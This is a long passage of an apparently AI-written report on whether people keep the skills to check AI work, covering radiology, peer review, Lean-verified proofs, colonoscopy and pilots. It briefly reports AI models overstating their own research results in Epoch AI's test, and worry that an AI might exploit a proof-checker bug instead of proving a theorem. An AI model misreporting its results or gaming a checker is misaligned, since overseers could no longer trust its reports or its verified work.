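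As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, this experiment used no real AI, so its results can't simply be applied to hospitals. It also compared readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, and included no unaided readings, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms each group would have rated correctly without suggestions.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read twenty brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. The system marks suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and in half of the scans it had wrongly marked at least one harmless vessel. Without the AI, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that these vessels were normal in 19 of 30 readings. With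 the AI, they were certain in only 7. The three very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times. But the inexperienced radiologists also found all of the real aneurysms with the AI, compared with 69% without it.

A few years of training may be enough to give people some protection against bad AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Trainees in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. The trainees worked from descriptions, so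 the result may not hold when people have to interpret the images themselves.

Experience seems to help less when the AI misses something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, describes a July 2026 study from the University of Nottingham. Ten professional mammogram readers looked at the same cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. But they correctly cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked than they had without it. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

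An experienced reader can look at a vessel the AI has marked and decide that the mark is wrong. If the AI marks nothing, she has to keep searching on her own, and the AI may have made her less inclined to do so. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments used different tasks and few people. But if it is right, the supervisor would face the same problem, because the mistake in the bird analysis was also an omission. If an AI reviewer gave him a list of possible problems that left out the blank cells, he might be less likely to find them than if he had no list.

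Resisting bad advice is useful only if people still accept good advice. In an art task described in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice cut non-experts' accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. In a professional dermatology task, accuracy fell less, from 51.0% to 43.9%, though the tasks and people were too different for a fair comparison. The people who did best against misleading advice on the art task tended to do worse when the AI was right, so some of them may simply have distrusted it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. An experienced scientist could likewise waste months by refusing to believe a surprising but true result.

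Laboratories can also control when people see the AI's answer. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* describes a 2021 experiment at Harvard in which people had to either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for the suggestion to appear. Both rules reduced over-reliance on the AI, although people disliked them. But committing to an answer first requires enough skill to produce one.

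The radiology experiments favour the insurance view, but they don't refute Cordasco. Experienced radiologists have read many images, but many have also corrected trainees and learned from later tests which of their own diagnoses were wrong. Any of these experiences could explain why they resist bad advice. To test Cordasco's claim directly, researchers would have to train one group only by having them judge other people's readings and correcting their judgements, then compare them with radiologists trained in the usual way.

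### Does using AI make people worse at checking?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. In this trial, mentioned earlier, software engineers who had an AI assistant did worse on the quiz afterwards. The task used Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once, which none of the engineers had used before. Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions that tested the skills a person needs to oversee AI-written code: finding errors, working out what code does, and understanding the concepts behind it.

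The groups differed most on questions about finding errors and least on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned to find errors because they made more of them and had to fix them on their own. If so, the failures taught people to check, which would support Richardson and colleagues. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this result is less secure than the difference in overall scores.

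They also watched screen recordings of how people in the AI group had used the assistant. Four people had it write the code and pasted in the result, and they averaged 39% in the quiz. Another four relied on it to check or repair their code, and they did worst, with 24%. But two people who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%, well above the average for people who had worked without AI. Those two had let a machine produce much of the work and still learned to judge it, as Cordasco would predict. Two people are far too few to prove anything, and they chose this approach themselves, so they may have been unusually curious or able.

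Other studies measure whether people can still solve problems, which is related to checking but not the same. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, which probably removed weak solvers from the group without AI, while the assistant helped similar people in the other group pass. The second experiment avoided this bias by testing everyone before the assistant appeared,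 and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

In the second experiment, most people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who had never had the assistant. The two groups of users had done about equally well beforehand, but they had chosen how to use the AI, so something else may explain the difference.

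A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to add fractions, so the people who relied on AI had probably missed some useful practice, and they may also have been less willing to try. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, while the others skipped 11%. Their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so they had little reason to persist, and a scientist with a paper at stake might behave differently. Still, checking often means working through something tedious without help. If people used to instant answers give up on problems sooner, they may also give up on checks sooner, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

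People may also misjudge how well they can check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. The participants also attempted four mathematical problems, and accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest problem, belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Participants were less confident that they could prove the answer than that it was right, so they had some idea of their limits.

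This study can't show that AI use caused the overconfidence. It had no comparison group without AI, the participants changed between surveys, and people tend to be overconfident about hard problems anyway. The survey also asked only those who had used ChatGPT on a problem how confident they were, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between them and the other participants. Saying that one could prove an answer correct is also different from finding an error in it.

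There is even less evidence about experienced scientists. In his essay in The Transmitter, Tim Requarth notes that nobody has directly studied what happens to working scientists' understanding when they hand their writing to AI. He doubts anyone ever will, because a good study would have to assign some established researchers to write their own grant applications and others not to, then follow both groups for a decade. A shorter test of whether researchers can still find faults in an analysis would be easier to arrange.

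### How well do skilled people check?

Even if skill helps people check, skilled people may still check badly. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in otherwise sound work and counting how many the checkers catch. In the best-known trial, from 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the journal BMJ. They asked 607 reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found, on average, between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors.

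A typical reviewer caught about 30% of the errors. If reviewers' misses were independent, two reviewers would together catch 51% (1 − 0.7²) and three would catch 66%. The real figures would probably be lower, because reviewers are likely to notice the same obvious errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier study with an invented paper, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, although validation is supposed to check this.

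Most of these reviewers were presumably researchers who could have produced a similar paper, so being able to do the work doesn't guarantee finding the faults in it. The best AI system in Litvak's test caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The human reviewers checked different papers with different errors, so the results don't show that AI is better than people at reviewing. But it isn't safe to assume that human reviewers kept as insurance would catch most errors.

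Evidence from peer review may also understate how well skilled people can check work. Reviewers usually get a finished paper and spend little time on it, about two hours in one trial. The supervisor has the raw data and the code, and he can ask the student what she did and take a week if he needs to. His knowledge of how volunteers fill in forms would be of little use if he had only the paper and it didn't mention blank cells.

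*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials, with 616 reviewers, that compared training, mentoring or feedback with a journal's usual procedure. On average these measures made no difference to the quality of the reviews, though the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. This is mildly discouraging for Cordasco, who wants people to learn judgement through correction, but it isn't a fair test of his proposal. The feedback, for example, was the editor's rating of a review, which wouldn't necessarily tell a reviewer which errors she had missed.

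A reviewer's background may affect how well they can check a paper. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistical or epidemiological analysis. This may be because people who have analysed data are better at judging other people's analyses. But an editor's rating doesn't show how many errors a reviewer found, and people who choose to study statistics may be more careful to begin with.

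AI systems sometimes catch errors that experts have missed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its answers first counted as wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. The model ended with 49 correct answers. Each problem had a definite final answer, so a disagreement between the model and the physicists gave people a clear reason to look again.

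Open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Their experience makes their verdict more credible, but they might have reached it without that experience. To find out, someone would have to give the same results to scientists who had never done such work and see whether they accepted them.

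People without much research experience can sometimes spot bad research with a simple measurement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI that was as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results and could have misled someone who read nothing else. But someone who compared the measured improvements could see that both models had fallen far short, even if she could never have invented a training method herself. An expert still had to choose a suitable method for the comparison.

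### Which checks need experience of the work?

People seem to need little of the skill that produced a piece of work to run limited checks on it. The student can check an antiderivative by differentiating it, compare a prediction with a new measurement, or count how many of the 4,000 bird counts reached the model. But she has to know that such a check exists and what it leaves out. In mathematics, computer programs can now check every step of a suitably written proof, which leaves people even less of this checking to do.

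Being able to produce the work seems most useful for working out why something is wrong. The engineers who had struggled with their own errors were better at explaining faults in code, and a scientist who has debugged her own analyses has probably seen many of the ways an agent's code could fail. She may be able to learn this by repairing broken analyses she is given, without writing everything from scratch. This would combine Cordasco's corrected judgement with the trial and error that Richardson and colleagues consider essential.

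Judging assumptions and noticing omissions probably depend more on knowledge of the subject. The supervisor caught the mistake about blank cells because he had entered field data, and catching it required only enough programming knowledge to see what the code did with a blank. A skilled programmer who had never worked with volunteers might have missed it. But the experienced mammogram readers also knew their subject, and they still overlooked cancers when the AI did. A person who checks for omissions may need both the right experience and a chance to look at the data before seeing the AI's account of it.

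These experiments mostly show the value of having learned a skill, and provide little evidence about the value of keeping it up. The radiologists who resisted bad advice had read more images than the others, but nobody tested how they would do after ten years of reading only with AI. The case for making the student do some analysis without AI during her training is therefore stronger than the case for making her supervisor keep practising throughout his career.

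## Which human skills matter when a computer can certify a proof?

Mathematicians have gone further than other scientists in letting machines check their results. Human and AI reviewers both miss errors, but if someone writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step against the rules of logic. Mathematics therefore shows which skills people still need once a machine checks results better than they do.

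### How a proof assistant works

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users share a library called Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, which anyone can use in a new proof.

A Lean user writes a formal statement of a theorem and a proof of it. Lean turns the proof into a proof object, a complete record of how the statement follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks each step.

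Suppose the theorem is that the square of an even number is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so the proof starts from n = 2k and has to supply a whole number whose double is n². That number is 2k², since 2k × 2k = 2 × 2k². If the author supplied k² instead, the kernel would reject the attempt, because there is no proof that 2k × 2k = 2 × k². It would do so whether the author was a professor or an AI, and however persuasive the accompanying explanation was.

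People used to translate proofs into this form by hand. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about how densely equal spheres can fill space, and its formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

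### How a correct proof can prove the wrong thing

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the line as well-formed, but no proof of it would pass. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake.

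A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors other than itself, so 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether any odd number is perfect. If someone defined perfect numbers in Lean but forgot to exclude the number itself, an AI could prove in a few lines that no odd number above 1 is perfect, because 1 and the number itself already add up to more than the number. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be about perfect numbers. A person who tested the definition on 6 would find the mistake, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12.

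Formal code can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think a computer had confirmed the conjecture.

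Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, but not against mistakes like the one about perfect numbers.

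### Who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all these other numbers have real part ½. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He released it only as Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

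Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had established:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with the version in Mathlib.
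4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

Loeffler and Stoll had published their work on the formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge and Claude had to prove a statement that other people had written.

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an online map of the code, identifies two files as containing the whole claim, which also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis. The other 175,185 files supply the proof, so a person who only wanted to know what was claimed did not have to read them.

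Checkers also looked at the axioms, because an author could otherwise add one that amounted to the theorem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms and confirmed that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out altered definitions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explained why the formal statements match the hypotheses that mathematicians know and scanned every file for unproved assumptions, and none of these checks required anyone to follow the argument.

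Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose AI had helped to find the proof. This connection is less of a concern because the verdicts came from the checking programs rather than from Claude's opinion, and both men published what others need to repeat the runs without any AI.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reported the next day that the shorter version proved the same theorems and that six checkers had accepted it.

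People understood far more of the first famous computer-assisted proof. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map must contain at least one of a long list of arrangements of regions. They used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours, because there were too many cases to check by hand. Appel and Haken had designed the strategy and could explain why it would prove the theorem if the calculations were correct. Their critics worried about the calculations, which other mathematicians later formalised in a proof assistant.

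The steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were certain before anyone could explain the whole argument. Alpöge had set the direction, but Claude outpaced him towards the end, and he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics in it.

### The skills that still keep errors out

A formalised result no longer depends on people checking the proof line by line. A referee who read all 17 million lines would be less reliable than the kernel, and would probably catch nothing it had missed. Referees still need the skill for papers that nobody has formalised. Three of OpenAI's October papers had to be retracted over a sign error, and Buzzard notes that none of them came with Lean code. But AI is taking over some of this checking too. Torres reports that a person's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, and that readers using AI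 models reported problems in it within hours.

People still need to be able to read formal statements and the definitions behind them. A program can confirm that two formal statements match, but somebody has to know that one of them means what mathematicians intend. When the definitions are familiar, this takes less effort than producing a proof. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean could spot the mistake about zero in the Fermat example. It also takes few people, because once experts have vetted a statement in Mathlib, everybody else can rely on it. Ecology is in a much worse position, because each survey may use blank cells differently and somebody has to check every survey. But new areas of mathematics need new definitions. At the time of Buzzard's post, a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

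Somebody also has to maintain the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner had never seen one do so unless asked. Lean's developers encourage people to run several independent checkers, in the hope that they won't share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

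Even reading a checker's output takes some expertise. An older version of con-leche declined to process the Riemann proof because it didn't support one construction the proof used, and Sutherland had to recognise that this wasn't a rejection. Another checker stopped on five files when it reached its default step limit, and accepted them after he raised the limit. Someone who didn't understand these messages might have announced that the proof had failed.

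People can use these skills with AI help. Breitner had Claude build an early prototype of a checker to his design, and Sutherland let Claude run the checks. They had to know what to ask for and what the results meant, which demands less than being able to do all the work alone.

### Explaining and extending a proof

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls a handwritten manuscript his supervisor gave him to read in 1985. He worked through it until he felt he had checked every step, but when his supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. But Fortnow says that struggling through early versions of two other proofs forced him to understand them well enough to explain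 them. Mathematicians who stop checking by hand may therefore lose some of the understanding they used to gain from it, much as calculator users lost practice in estimating.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes verified findings from understood ones, which people can explain, defend and contest. By 21 November, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified but not yet understood. Mathematicians started working on an explanation at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide deduces the hypothesis from thirteen claims in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet prove any of them in full. These gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof covers them.

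A result from October shows how quickly experts can improve an explanation. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables, each of which can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether some combination satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted this with an algorithm whose running time, leaving out less important factors, is

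2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction multiplying n shrinks very slowly as n grows, but it eventually falls below any fixed c. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when n is 2^16 and still 0.5 when n is 2^256.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs by 28 October, aiming for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm. Fortnow advises readers who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's proof. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simpler refutation. By contrast, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), a separate refutation that an internal Claude model found, appeared in an online repository with the label "Human understanding: some parts".

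OpenAI's proof already had a machine-checked Lean version, so the simpler proofs mainly helped people understand why the hypothesis was false. It is unclear how much AI helped O'Donnell and Kintali. Their work is good evidence that experts want proofs they can follow and can get them quickly with the tools they have, but it doesn't show that they could do so without AI.

Experts also worked out the theorem's consequences, which a kernel doesn't reveal when it confirms the proof. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Programmers therefore gain nothing from the algorithm yet, but theorists have to reconsider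 many results that assumed the hypothesis.

A formal proof may also be hard to build on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company's AI completed a formal proof about sphere packing that a team of mathematicians had been working on. The team found it easier to write its own code, still with AI's help, than to clean up the code the company's AI had produced. Avigad and colleagues want formal libraries that people can use to generalise results and find connections between fields. They fear that a rush to formalise everything could produce millions of lines of code that nobody uses.

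### Who will have these skills later?

Mathematicians have started to set out what they want to keep. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a conference in the Netherlands and appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It says proofs are valuable both because they give certainty and because they show why a result is true. It warns that AI can produce plausible but wrong arguments, and that formal proofs carry this risk too, because someone has to translate concepts between their human and computer versions.

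The declaration holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of published work and encourages them to provide formal proofs where feasible. It suggests that professional bodies might require people to describe the central arguments of automated results. A journal with such a rule could not publish Alpöge's code by itself. But the declaration doesn't recommend that mathematicians practise working without AI, so it supports the insurance view only in part. It calls on them to preserve understanding and judgement, without saying how much unaided work that takes.

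It also holds that nobody should, in principle, need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. Checking a proof can already require unusual equipment. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof was easier to check independently. Sutherland's fastest check needed about 50 gigabytes and took less than four minutes on a powerful machine.

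Learning to read formal definitions in advanced number theory usually takes years, and many young mathematicians are thinking of leaving. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), published in October, reports a survey of graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. The survey received 268 replies, according to DeepTech's Chinese report on it, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Nearly 70% of respondents had become less willing to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three-quarters said the pace of AI was draining their motivation for research. Over half of those who used AI in their research didn't like using it.

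The three researchers first planned the questionnaire for their own department at MIT, and it spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Some who are less willing to stay may still stay. But the respondents answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, and the proof is unlikely to have reassured many of them. Mathematics may need only a few people to vet statements and maintain proof checkers, but it has usually found them among the many more who came to prove theorems. If most of that larger group leave, the field may have to train and pay people specifically for this work.

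### Where no proof checker exists

A proof assistant can certify what follows from a scientific model, but not whether the model describes the world. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow have solutions that blow up, meaning some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations must stop describing the fluid before then, and scientists need experiments to find out when.

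The student with the bird counts could also have a formal proof for part of her analysis. Lean could certify that if blank cells are missing records, scattered at random, then her model estimates the trend correctly. The proof could be valid but wouldn't apply to her data, because the blanks in her files are really zeros. Anyone can test a definition of perfect numbers on the number 6, but to find out what a blank cell means, somebody has to ask the volunteers or have done the counting.

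## How have other professions kept skills they rarely use?

Machines have taken over work that doctors, pilots, reactor operators and naval officers may still have to do themselves. Regulators require some of them to practise and only encourage others, while the US Navy stopped teaching a skill and later reversed that decision. Their experience can help a laboratory estimate how fast its people would lose a skill and what it would take to keep it, and decide how to check whether they still have it.

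### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one. AI systems mark anything in the camera's video that looks like a growth.

The Polish endoscopists in the deskilling study worked at four centres where a trial switched the AI on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 procedures from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same doctors did on days without AI in the three months after. The share of procedures in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as mentioned earlier. After the researchers adjusted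 for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were still 31% lower.

These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they probably didn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors got used to the AI's help and became less motivated and less focused without it. Patients would suffer either way, but a doctor who has become less attentive may recover much faster than one who has lost the skill.

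The AI may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed and the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before the centres had AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen even if no doctor had got worse. The two centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most, as we would expect if they had just had an unusually good three months. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that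 AI alone had made the doctors worse.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm, because this figure doesn't depend on laboratory results.

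| Procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The less experienced doctors' final figure was better than their first, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so these doctors don't seem to have learned anything lasting from the AI.

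The Norwegian trial found no deskilling, but it doesn't directly contradict the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once doctors stop using the AI. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted result is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

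*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Like the doctors in Poland, they worked with and without AI during the same period. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline between 2021 and 2023. However, doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

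The studies leave open whether experienced doctors who are used to AI look less carefully on days without it. None of them shows a lasting loss of skill. They also provide little evidence about never-skilling, because even the least experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

### What the AI adds

A hospital has to weigh any loss of skill against the benefit of the AI while it is in use. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The three systems with the best evidence raised detection rates by 15% to 26% relative to colonoscopy without AI.

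Budzyń and colleagues think trials of AI may exaggerate its benefit. If the doctors in a trial also use AI on other patients, their performance without it may already have dropped, which makes the AI look better. In Poland, for example, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors had reached 28.4% before they had it.

A large American study avoids most of this problem because its comparison hospitals received no AI from the study for doctors to get used to. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) studied the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The AI facilities therefore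 gained 4.9 percentage points relative to the others.

If this gain replaces the 20% improvement in the earlier rough calculation, the share of procedures that must use AI for patients as a group to be better off rises only from about 51% to about 55%.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the veterans' hospitals used the results to decide to buy AI for all their facilities, which do about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. The study had not established whether their doctors would lose skill or whether patients would get less cancer. A quarter of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey worried about relying on the AI too much. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of American health records in which cancers that appear between scheduled colonoscopies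 were nearly half as common with AI as in earlier practice. This is encouraging, but other improvements over the same years may explain part of the difference.

The profession has not agreed on how to keep the skill. In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a position statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). It recommends that doctors learn basic endoscopy before they use AI, and that hospitals monitor detection rates before, during and after they introduce it. According to the statement, a hospital may need a period without AI to see how well its doctors perform on their own, and could consider withdrawing the system if it does harm. The statement isn't binding and doesn't specify how much practice doctors should get without AI. Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish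 and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Pilots lose the thinking before the flying

Airlines have used automation for much longer than endoscopists have, and researchers have tested which parts of a skill fade first. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand from basic instruments. The researchers recorded how often each pilot strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course, and asked what they were thinking about as they flew.

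Pilots who rarely practised flying by hand could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. For example, *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, describes difficulty keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research from the 1970s had found the same pattern in pilots who took a break from flying. They kept well-learned hand skills, but after only a few months they got noticeably worse at remembering procedures and working out where they were.

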